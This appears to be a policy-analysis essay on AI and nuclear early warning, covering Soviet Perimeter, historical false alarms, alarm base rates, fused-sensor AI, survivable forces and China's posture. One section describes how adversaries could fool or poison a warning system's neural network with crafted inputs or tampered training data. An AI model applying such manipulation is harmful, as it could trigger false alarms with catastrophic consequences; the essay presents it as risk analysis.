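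Accounts differ on what role people played in the Soviet "Dead Hand" system. Blair mentions only a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures". An account posted on Daily Kos (2009) says three or four duty officers in a deep bunker had a checklist: whether leaders had switched the system on, whether all contact with them had stopped, and whether there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, the officers had the power to launch. It also says Soviet planners considered removing the officers but decided that was too risky. Analysts at RAND, by contrast, describe an automated system that could launch without oversight from national leaders.

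The best evidence that the Soviet Union had not fully automated nuclear retaliation is a 1985 Soviet document, which Podvig discusses in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. He wanted leaders to switch it on in a crisis and tell the adversary that they had done so. Belyakov would hardly have complained if such a system had already existed, but the document is not evidence of what was built afterwards.

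In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter was a communication system with no automatic response. In 2025 he was more careful. He still concluded that the system had never operated in the fully automatic mode, so someone in the chain of command would have had to assess the situation. But he said outsiders did not know how much freedom the operators at the reserve command post had. Ryabikhin mentions what he calls unconfirmed reports that the system uses AI software. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

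People who knew the Soviet Perimeter system say it was meant to slow leaders down. Thompson (2009) quotes Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the Soviet missile forces, who said it existed "to avoid a tragic mistake". Leaders faced with an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. No explosions would follow if the warning was false, and someone could still retaliate after the leaders were dead if it was real. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another informant, Zheleznyakov, who said the aim was to "cool down all these hotheads".

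This is a strong argument for being able to retaliate late, but it does not support Lowther and McGiffin's design. Perimeter needed evidence that bombs had exploded, which is much easier to get than evidence that missiles are on their way. Their design would act while the missiles were still in flight, so it would automate the judgement that Perimeter was supposed to let leaders postpone.

Once leaders had switched Perimeter on, a communications failure combined with a false sensor reading might have persuaded the crew to launch. The RAND analysts treat a false indication from the system as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. Blair thought that nobody could know how likely an accidental launch was, but that the risk would clearly rise in a crisis.

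### Whether surviving short warning makes it safe

The Cold War record is good evidence that a country can deter an attack with only 15 minutes' warning, since both superpowers did so for decades. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe was. If the chance of a mistaken nuclear launch had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would still have been about two in three.

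Archives document what weapons could do, what officials feared and which proposals they turned down, but not what a leader would have done with ten minutes left, because no leader is known to have faced a real attack. Soviet records are also very thin. Podvig says there is almost no documentary evidence about accidents and that most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

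The interviews have to be read with care. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected testimony from former Soviet officials for a Pentagon office. The officials knew the system from the inside, but they were recalling a state that had collapsed or was collapsing, and some had reasons to make their own work look prudent. The sources also overlap. Thompson relies on Yarynich for the purpose of Perimeter, and Podvig's account of its conditions draws partly on a book by Yarynich, so two similar descriptions may come from one man.

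Some of the conditions that Podvig thinks kept the risk down may no longer hold. Soviet forces could wait for explosions before retaliating, but since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to leave attackers uncertain, and that the underlying procedures may not have changed.

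Soviet operators also distrusted their equipment, which had a poor record, so they tended to treat strange signals as faults. More reliable sensors and software would produce fewer false alarms, but people might be less likely to question the ones that remained.

Other nuclear states have less experience, and some are much closer to their rivals. Ryabikhin wrote in 2019 that only Russia and the United States had full-scale missile warning systems. India and Pakistan have never had the half hour of warning that allowed Washington and Moscow to develop their procedures. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that countries are most likely to accept risky automation when they doubt that their forces could retaliate after a first strike. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces fits that pattern. It calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike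 if an attack endangers the command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry it out.

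## False alarms and what error rates imply

Software that assesses warnings at machine speed is only useful if it is usually right when it reports an attack. Nobody can measure that directly, because no country has ever come under nuclear missile attack. But warning systems have often raised false alarms, and the causes of several are well documented in official records. These cases give some idea of which mistakes better software would prevent.

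### A simulated attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and ICBMs, falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that test data had entered the computers that processed live warnings.

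The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "inexplicably" reached the regular display. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. NORAD could not reproduce the failure exactly, and four months later its commander still didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million.

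According to the National Security Archive, NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD officers later said that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very likely false. Taking eight minutes still leaves time to respond to an ICBM, which takes 30 minutes to arrive, but it would use up most or all of the four to nine minutes' notice that a weapon disguised as a satellite might give.

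The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to decide, and he was a minute away from calling him when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which points to November. The figure of 2,200 fits June better, because a fault was filling the screens with 2s at the time.

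Software that examined only the incoming data might have done worse than the officers. Engineers had designed the data to resemble an attack, and Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had all the signatures of a full-scale strike. A model trained on simulated attacks might well have classified this one as real. But the satellites and radars had detected no launches, and a simple program could have spotted the mismatch in seconds.

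Podvig describes a similar accident in the Soviet Union in January 1978. The commander of a radar unit in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. An alarm about a missile attack from China reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

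### A faulty chip, June 1980

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Podvig uses declassified documents to reconstruct the next American case, which began at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
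| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the Senate's investigators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), traced the fault to a chip in a communications device. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route and stayed correct, but its staff could not see what the other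 posts were receiving.

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from post to post. SAC and the Pentagon could check the sensors because they received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, as well as NORAD's processed version.

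Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings of this period had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Podvig is also critical. NORAD had assessed the information as false by minute 15, yet the duty officer still raised the level of the conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did so to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig finds that explanation too generous. The warheads from a real ICBM attack would have landed by the time the conference ended. Podvig thinks officers who gave this much weight to random numbers would find it even harder to dismiss an assessment from a sophisticated AI system.

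Ordinary software could have caught this error at once by comparing each outgoing message with the data that went into it. NORAD later added such a check. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, describes how NORAD's first repair failed. After 3 June, NORAD installed a program change to recognise a repeat of the error, but the change did not stop the false numbers when they appeared again on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Sending the warning faster would have made things worse, since SAC had already reacted within two minutes.

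The chip may not be the whole explanation. Extra 2s do not account for the 6 missiles displayed on 6 June, or the 9,000 displayed during a six-second glitch in May. NORAD also told Brown that it could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

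Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a likely cause. The satellite was almost 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. But close to the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up, and high clouds could then reflect sunlight straight into the infrared sensor. This explanation is partly a guess, because nobody has confirmed that there were clouds in the right place, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

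Radars alone might have given Soviet leaders 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30. Petrov's crew spent part of the time checking the equipment and software, and found no faults. But the satellite's picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov also reasoned that the United States was unlikely to attack without warning, and would use far more than five missiles if it did. He knew the system was new and that false alarms happened. According to Physics Today, the ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual.

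Podvig praises Petrov's judgement but thinks the popular story that he prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently gone to the General Staff automatically, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false even without Petrov. At most, they and the political leaders would have sent the preliminary command and then waited for explosions.

In this case the original error came from the software, and automatic transmission spread it faster. From 1984 the Soviet Union apparently kept another satellite over the eastern Atlantic so that at least one of the two views would be free of reflections. Engineers later added filters for such reflections, but they had to understand the effect first.

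### A Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, roughly as high as an ICBM warhead. A Russian radar detected it, and by all indications the warning system raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian magazine.

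EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says on a history page that Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack". Smithsonian magazine describes the incident as the only known activation of a nuclear briefcase in response to a possible attack. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase. But Podvig reports that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed this, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin was watching a demonstration of the briefcase on the day after the launch. Even if he had used it during the alarm, he could only have issued the preliminary command, and no account says he issued it.

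The radar was working properly and had detected a real rocket. Software that compared launches with published notices would have helped, but only if someone had entered Norway's notice. Better tracking software might also have shown sooner that the rocket was flying away from Russia.

### How often an alarm would be real

The alarms of 1983 and 1995 began with real signals that resembled a missile launch. Warning systems receive so many such signals that even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the time when it reports an attack. An illustration with invented numbers shows why.

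Suppose a system detects 1,000 launch-like events a year and mistakes 1 in 10,000 for an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system never misses one.

- Expected false alarms per year: 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1, or one every ten years.
- Expected real attacks per year: 0.001, or one every thousand years.
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.001 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001), or about 1 per cent.

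The mathematical case for dual phenomenology rests on adding a second sensor that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Both would wrongly report an attack in only 1 in 100 million events, or 0.00001 times a year. If the system raises an alarm only when both agree, the share of alarms that are real is 0.001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001), or about 99 per cent.

The number of events is realistic, if a little low. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,622 conferences at American command posts about possible launches and other sensor events in 1979, and 2,228 in the first half of 1980. The command posts held four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months. Two of these followed sensor detections, or about one for every 1,900 lower-level conferences. The assumed error rate is therefore lower than the recorded rate at that stage.

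One of these detections was of four missiles that the Soviet Union had fired for training, one of them on an unusual course. The other was of a falling rocket body that a radar misclassified as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

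Nobody knows the chance of an attack, and it changes with events. If a crisis raised it to 1 in 10 a year, half the alarms from a single sensor would be real. Leaders would be right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but they would also be more likely to believe a false one. Petrov made a rough version of this calculation when he judged a surprise attack unlikely.

### When one model reads both sensors

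The second sensor helps this much only if its mistakes are independent. In the example, the share of alarms that are real is:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.1 × c)

where c is the chance that the second sensor also reports an attack when the first has raised a false alarm.

| Chance that the second sensor repeats the first one's mistake | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (fully independent) | 99% |
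| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| Always | 1% |

An AI model that combines infrared and radar data into a single judgement could link their errors, even though the sensors work on different physical principles. Suppose the infrared data wrongly suggest a launch. The model calculates where a radar should detect the missile and finds a weak, noisy echo near that point. The echo would mean nothing by itself, but the model treats it as confirmation. A faulty software update could also corrupt the model's reading of both feeds. If the model repeated every infrared false alarm, only 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, the same as with no radar.

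In a similar incident in June 1980, the satellites and radars worked correctly, but a single device later in the chain corrupted the warning. Staff at the other command posts could see the error because they had direct sensor data to compare with the warning. If they had received only a combined assessment, they would have lacked their best evidence that the warning was wrong.

Fusing faint signals from two sensors can reveal an object that neither would detect alone, which could help with gliders. One way to keep the independent check is to have separate software judge each feed and show people both results. The two programs would need different designs and training data, or they might make the same mistakes. After the second alarm in June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

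If a government used a second infrared satellite to confirm a glider instead of waiting for radar, the different viewing angle would guard against reflections like those of 1983, but not against a fault in software that both satellites used. If the second satellite repeated one in ten of the first one's mistakes, only 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

### Almost no real attacks to learn from

A developer can collect many examples of events that are not attacks. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that Russia had gained an "enviable" database of natural phenomena from more than 15 years of satellite warning. For examples of attacks, the developer has to use substitutes such as test flights, training launches and simulations. A real attack might look different, especially if it also damaged the sensors. A model could perform perfectly on simulated attacks because it had learned their designers'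 assumptions.

The false-alarm rate is easier to test, but testing it takes a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 events in a row without a false alarm. At 1,000 events a year, that would take 30 years without changing the software. For one sensor to match the 99 per cent that two independent sensors achieve in the example, its error rate would have to be 1 in 100 million, which would take about 300 million events to demonstrate.

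Past data are least useful when the sensors are new. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive. The reflections of 1983 caused a false alarm in a satellite system that had formally entered service only nine months earlier. The tracking satellites that the Pentagon is now launching will also encounter effects that are missing from older records. GAO wrote in 1981 that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

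### How an adversary could exploit the software

Horowitz and colleagues describe two ways an attacker can deliberately cause errors in deep neural networks, the type of AI behind most recent progress. The attacker can craft an input that the network misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with its training data so that it learns the wrong thing. In 2019 they wrote that the first problem had no known solution, and that such systems were not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control.

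To use either method, an attacker would need access to the data or a way to change what the sensors detect, as well as some knowledge of the model. This makes both methods much harder than fooling a public image classifier. But an attacker who knew which features the model associated with satellite launches could try to imitate them with an orbital weapon. If one model judged both feeds, the attacker would have to fool only that model.

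A rival planning an attack has more reason to hide it than to fake one, since any retaliation would be aimed at the rival. A third party might want to fake one. A rival could also cause many small false alarms until operators stopped trusting the system. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one.

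### What software could do better

Supporters of automation can reply that software could reduce false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has improved safety in airliners and nuclear power plants. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report the argument that effective systems could make warning more accurate as well as faster. Software also doesn't get tired, which would be useful during overnight alarms like the one at 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980.

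The reply is convincing for software that checks other parts of the system. A program that continuously compared the displays with the sensors could have exposed the false data of 1979 and 1980 before the bomber crews reached their aircraft. In the illustration, if software cut a single sensor's false-alarm rate by a factor of ten, false alarms would come once a century instead of once a decade, but only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. A hundredfold cut would raise that share to 50 per cent, still far below what adding a second, independent sensor achieves without improving either one.

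That argument is much less convincing for software that also acts on what it receives. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault automatically sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig writes that the staff at all but one recognised the mistake and did not carry out the order. Software built to obey any properly formatted order would have put every unit on alert.

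## Analysis of surviving forces and whether a fast launch is needed

Software that assesses an attack within seconds is valuable only if the president has to respond before the warheads land. Critics of launch on warning say the president does not. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so they would survive a first strike and could retaliate hours or days later. An attacker who knows this cannot hope to escape retaliation by striking fast. The president can therefore wait until nobody doubts that the attack is real, and assessing it a few minutes sooner adds little to deterrence.

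This rebuttal holds only if the submarines stay hidden, someone with the authority to order a launch survives, and the order reaches the crews. It also assumes that the United States can tolerate losing the missiles in its silos.

### What would remain if the United States lost every silo

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,670 strategic warheads deployed. About 400 are on missiles in silos, 970 are on submarine missiles and 300 are at bomber bases. The last detailed official count under the New START treaty, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, was similar, with 981 warheads on submarine missiles in September 2022. The treaty expired in February 2026.

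The 970 warheads include those on submarines in port, which an attacker could destroy. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*, using figures from about 2021, lists 12 operational submarines, with four or five on constant alert in their patrol areas. At an average of 81 warheads each, the submarines on alert carry about 320 to 400.

| What the attack destroys | Warheads left | Share of 1,670 |
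|---|---|---|
| All silos | 1,270 | 76% |
| All silos and bomber bases | 970 | 58% |
| Everything except the submarines on alert | 320 to 400 | 19 to 24% |
| The same, plus one submarine on alert | 240 to 320 | 15 to 19% |

The last two rows describe a surprise attack in peacetime, when American bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. In a crisis the Navy could send more submarines to sea, and the Air Force could scatter its bombers among small airfields, which it has practised since 2019. Even the lowest figure is three times the 80 American targets that Soviet planners once counted on destroying with their surviving mobile missiles.

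An attack on the silos would also use up much of the attacker's own force. The United States has 450 silos, including 50 empty ones that it keeps ready for use. Aiming two warheads at each would take 900, half of the roughly 1,800 strategic warheads that *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) lists as deployed by Russia. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that supports the silo force, argues that this requirement deters a first strike, because an attacker could not disarm the United States without launching an enormous one. That is a good argument for having silos, but it does not require launching from them early, because they would absorb the attacker's warheads even if the president waited.

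### What force-exchange models leave out

The table is a very simple force-exchange model, a calculation of what each side has left after an attack. More detailed models estimate how many silos survive with a formula like this:

survivors = N × (1 − p)ⁿ

N is the number of silos, p is the chance that one warhead destroys a silo, and n is the number of warheads aimed at each. With 400 silos and two warheads for each, 16 silos survive if p is 80 per cent and 64 if it is 60 per cent.

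The formula assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. In a real attack, the first explosion might disable the second warhead on its way in, or one guidance fault might affect every missile of the same type. No country has fired hundreds of warheads at once, so nobody can check p under those conditions.

Simple models also count weapons on the assumption that the order to use them will arrive. Suppose 320 warheads survive, but there is a 10 per cent chance that no order reaches any submarine. The attacker would face either 320 warheads or none, and a desperate government might gamble on none. Averaging the two outcomes gives 288 warheads, which makes the loss look small. The number of warheads needed to deter a particular leader depends on that leader and cannot be calculated this way.

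### The case for not losing the silos

The most direct reply to the rebuttal is that 400 warheads are worth saving. Silo missiles are also the quickest to launch. Kristensen and colleagues quote 2024 guidance that calls for deterring Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, so after a Russian strike the remaining warheads would have to serve for retaliation and still deter China and North Korea. That would be manageable with 1,270 warheads left, but with 320 the president would face hard choices about what to hold back.

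A more troubling possibility is an attack on the silos that kills relatively few people. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, consider warheads accurate to within a few metres, which better navigation sensors might make possible in 10 to 20 years. Such warheads could destroy silos with a thousandth of today's explosive power, so an attack on the silos might kill 10,000 to 40,000 people, compared with 1 to 7 million using current weapons. The attacker might hope that the president would hesitate to retaliate because doing so would put intact cities at risk. But destroying bomber bases and buried command posts would still require large warheads, so an attempt to disarm the country completely would kill several million.

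Gliders make it harder to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed. Fetter and Sankaran calculate the effect for a flight from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky to the silos around Minot, North Dakota. They assume that the president must order a launch at least nine minutes before impact.

| | Ballistic warhead | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Baseline | 3 minutes earlier |
| Radar confirmation | Baseline | 9 minutes later |
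| Time to decide after radar confirmation | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

This route favours the defender most because it passes almost directly over the American radar in Greenland. On other routes the president would have even less time. If RAND's older estimate is right and the missiles need only seven minutes, the president would have four minutes against the glider instead of two.

A loss of 12 minutes strongly supports Lowther and McGiffin's idea of attack-time compression. Fetter and Sankaran still doubt that the loss matters much, because Russia or China would need hundreds of intercontinental gliders to threaten most of the silos. If either country built that many, the United States could accept infrared detections of both the launch and the glide as confirmation, which would recover most of the lost time without AI. Even if the president could no longer launch on warning, about three-quarters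 of the deployed warheads would still be outside the silos.

### Leaders and communications are easier to destroy than submarines

Submarine crews could survive an attack and never receive an order to respond. This risk is a stronger objection to waiting than the loss of the silos. A few warheads on Washington and the main command posts, perhaps disguised as satellites until the last minutes, might kill the president and most possible successors. The submarines would deter such an attack only if the attacker believed that someone could still command them afterward.

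An attacker might also try to break the communications with a cyberattack. Fetter and Sankaran recall that in the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to American submarines. The Pentagon has since found serious weaknesses in newer weapons, including the submarines and silo missiles now in development.

Fetter and Sankaran also describe how Russia disabled satellite modems just before invading Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine's forces lost an important means of communication but still mounted an effective defence. They infer that such attacks may work only once, and best against an opponent who does not expect them. Testing one against a rival's real system in peacetime is also very hard. Trust in its hackers is therefore unlikely to lead a government to start a nuclear war, although a government that had already decided to attack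 might also use cyberattacks.

A false belief that communications are failing could be as dangerous as a real failure, because it would push a leader to act while orders can still get through. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that members of a US-China security dialogue fear an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Software that made a fast launch easier would raise the danger in such a case.

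Faster assessment could help leaders reach safety or hand over authority before an attack, but it would not repair a broken communications link to the submarines. Automated retaliation would need surviving computers and communications, and if those survived, a human successor could use them to give the order. The only clear advantage of automation is that it would still work if every authorised person were dead.

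Some new technology makes the communications harder to destroy. The United States now relies on a few large satellites to reach its nuclear forces. Fetter and Sankaran suggest adding thousands of small ones in low orbit, like those in SpaceX's Starlink network, so that an attacker could not shoot them down faster than rockets replaced them. Their argument covers attacks on satellites one at a time, but a nuclear explosion in space, which Stein thinks Russia has been preparing for, could disable many at once. The military would therefore still need radio links that do not depend on satellites.

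### Could AI find the submarines?

If rivals learned to track submarines, waiting to launch would become much riskier. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks this is happening. His *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) argues that AI can track submarines, mobile missiles and groups of leaders by combining data from phones, cameras, drones and satellites. He compares this to a car insurer tracking a customer's driving through a phone app.

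The comparison works well for leaders, whose staff and guards may carry phones. It works less well for submarines, because drivers agree to install the app, while submarine crews try to give off no signals. AI can find a faint pattern in sensor data, but only if the sensors detect something.

Fetter and Sankaran calculate how hard that would be. An American submarine can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres, about four-fifths of the world's oceans, and stay within range of targets in Russia. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a well-protected submarine from a few hundred metres away. Suppose that a future quantum sensor could do so from 5 kilometres:

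- A drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour would search a strip 10 kilometres wide, or 28,800 square kilometres a day.
- Searching the whole patrol area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in the air at all times, roughly the number of airliners in flight at any moment.
- Underwater drones, at a tenth of the speed, would have to number about 100,000.

One search a day would not be enough for an attack either, because even at a slow 5 knots, a submarine travels more than 200 kilometres in a day. Radar satellites could not track it between searches, because a submarine moving at that speed 100 metres down makes no detectable surface waves.

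Instead of searching the open ocean, a rival could wait in narrow straits or follow each submarine as it left port. This is a more realistic threat, especially to a country with only one or two submarines at sea. A pursuing drone would probably need a nuclear reactor to keep up for months, and the submarine could release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys. If a country built a worldwide search network, its rivals would probably see it growing over several years. They could respond with decoys, quieter submarines or larger patrols long before they had to entrust a launch to software.

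### Finding and destroying mobile launchers

Trucks that carry missiles are easier to find than submarines, and the sensors for finding them are getting much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 military radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. One of these covers about a hundredth of the area that the larger design could, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch the ground continuously, at night and through cloud.

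Software would then have to pick out the launchers from ordinary traffic. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a program that mistook only 1 in 10,000 other vehicles for a launcher could still report about 100 false targets for each real one. That ratio implies a million sightings of other vehicles per launcher, so it makes most sense if the satellites look at the same traffic many times. If 100 launchers were hiding among five million vehicles, a single look would produce 500 false targets, or five per launcher, which is still a serious problem for an attacker who has to destroy all the launchers.

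Recognition software can also fail without its operators noticing. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on images of a single missile seen from an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. That was in 2021, and newer models may do much better, but a defender can save its best disguises for a war, so the attacker may never get to train its software on them. In the 1980s Soviet engineers worked on a mobile missile whose carrier looked the same as an ordinary lorry.

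The attacker also has to hit the launchers. Long-range missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and American ones cannot receive a new target in flight, so the attacker would have to bombard everywhere a launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use other roads or drive off them. At 36 warheads each, destroying 100 dispersed launchers would take 3,600 warheads, more than twice as many as the United States has deployed.

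An attacker could avoid most of this work by striking before the launchers leave their garrisons. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay from July 2026, considers a surprise peacetime attack with weapons that arrive in under 10 minutes. It argues that Russia's and China's mobile missiles would then be easy targets, leaving only a few submarines to find. This scenario gives some support to the case for a fast launch, because a defender who could launch within a few minutes would be safer.

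But the essay's plan also requires a missile defence that can stop whatever survives. According to the essay, the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If each one engaged a different warhead, together they would stop about 24. The essay predicts that AI will make a constellation of about 100,000 space interceptors affordable by the mid-2030s. AI may be able to design such a system sooner, but somebody would still have to build, launch and test it, and the country it was meant to disarm would be able to see this.

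An attacker would have to do all of this at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists suppressing launch on warning, destroying the submarines and destroying the mobile launchers among the requirements. If each had an 80 per cent chance of success and the chances were independent, all three would succeed only about half the time. (They may not be independent, since a large lead in AI could help with all of them.)

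### Smaller arsenals

The rebuttal was built around American submarines, and several other countries have much less to fall back on. These are Kristensen and colleagues' estimates for early 2026:

| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile | How ready they are |
|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | Perhaps 34 deployed, the rest in storage |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 available for submarines |
| India | 190 | Nearly all in storage, apart from their missiles; a few may sometimes be at sea |
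| Pakistan | 170 | All in storage, apart from their missiles |
| North Korea | 60 | None counted as deployed |

India and Pakistan could not respond to a surprise attack by launching on warning, however quickly software confirmed it, because crews would first have to fit warheads to the missiles. Keeping the warheads separate protects both countries from a launch caused by a false alarm. They would lose this protection if they assembled and deployed their weapons in a crisis, which is also when a neighbour's missiles, a few minutes away, would put them under the most pressure to act.

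The argument for a fast response fits North Korea best, because it has few weapons and obviously fears losing its leader. But it has no known network of warning satellites and long-range radars, and software cannot assess an attack without data. The countries with the most reason to want machine-speed assessment are therefore among the least able to use it. They might instead choose a cruder and more dangerous trigger, such as the loss of contact with the leadership.

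Submarines could eventually give these countries a safer option. Kristensen and Korda (2026) describe China's work on new missile submarines in *World nuclear forces*, and they note in a related summary that submarine-based nuclear weapons have been spreading among the four nuclear-armed states of the Indo-Pacific. But a first submarine provides little security if it is noisy or spends most of its time in port.

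### China's move towards launching on warning

For decades China's plan was to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes this as a way to keep China and the United States vulnerable to each other, which many Chinese experts believe makes both an arms race and a nuclear war less likely. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government repeated that it would not use nuclear weapons first and would keep only a minimal force, according to the Arms Control Association.

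China's newer forces would allow a quicker response. Kristensen and Korda report an American assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and they say China is developing an early-warning system. The Pentagon expects China to adopt launch on warning under the name "early warning counterstrike".

The silos do not prove that China has adopted this posture. They are easy to find, which gives Beijing a reason to launch from them early, but they could also help its missiles survive an attack. China has built about 320, and an attacker who did not know which ones held armed missiles might have to use 640 warheads, two per silo, to target them all. Kristensen and Korda think the silos are meant to strengthen China's ability to strike second. With perhaps 34 warheads deployed, China could not launch many missiles on warning today unless it had armed more beforehand.

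In principle, China could launch on warning without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because the other side would already have fired. But if the warning was false, China would have started the war.

Fear of American technology is one reason for the change. Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University warned in 2018 that accurate conventional weapons could threaten a rival's nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, finds that Chinese experts worry AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and lead to escalation, even as China pursues similar technology.

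Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of The New York Times, published the broadest review of this literature on 23 November 2026 after reading more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to the summary of his review in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), Chinese military researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

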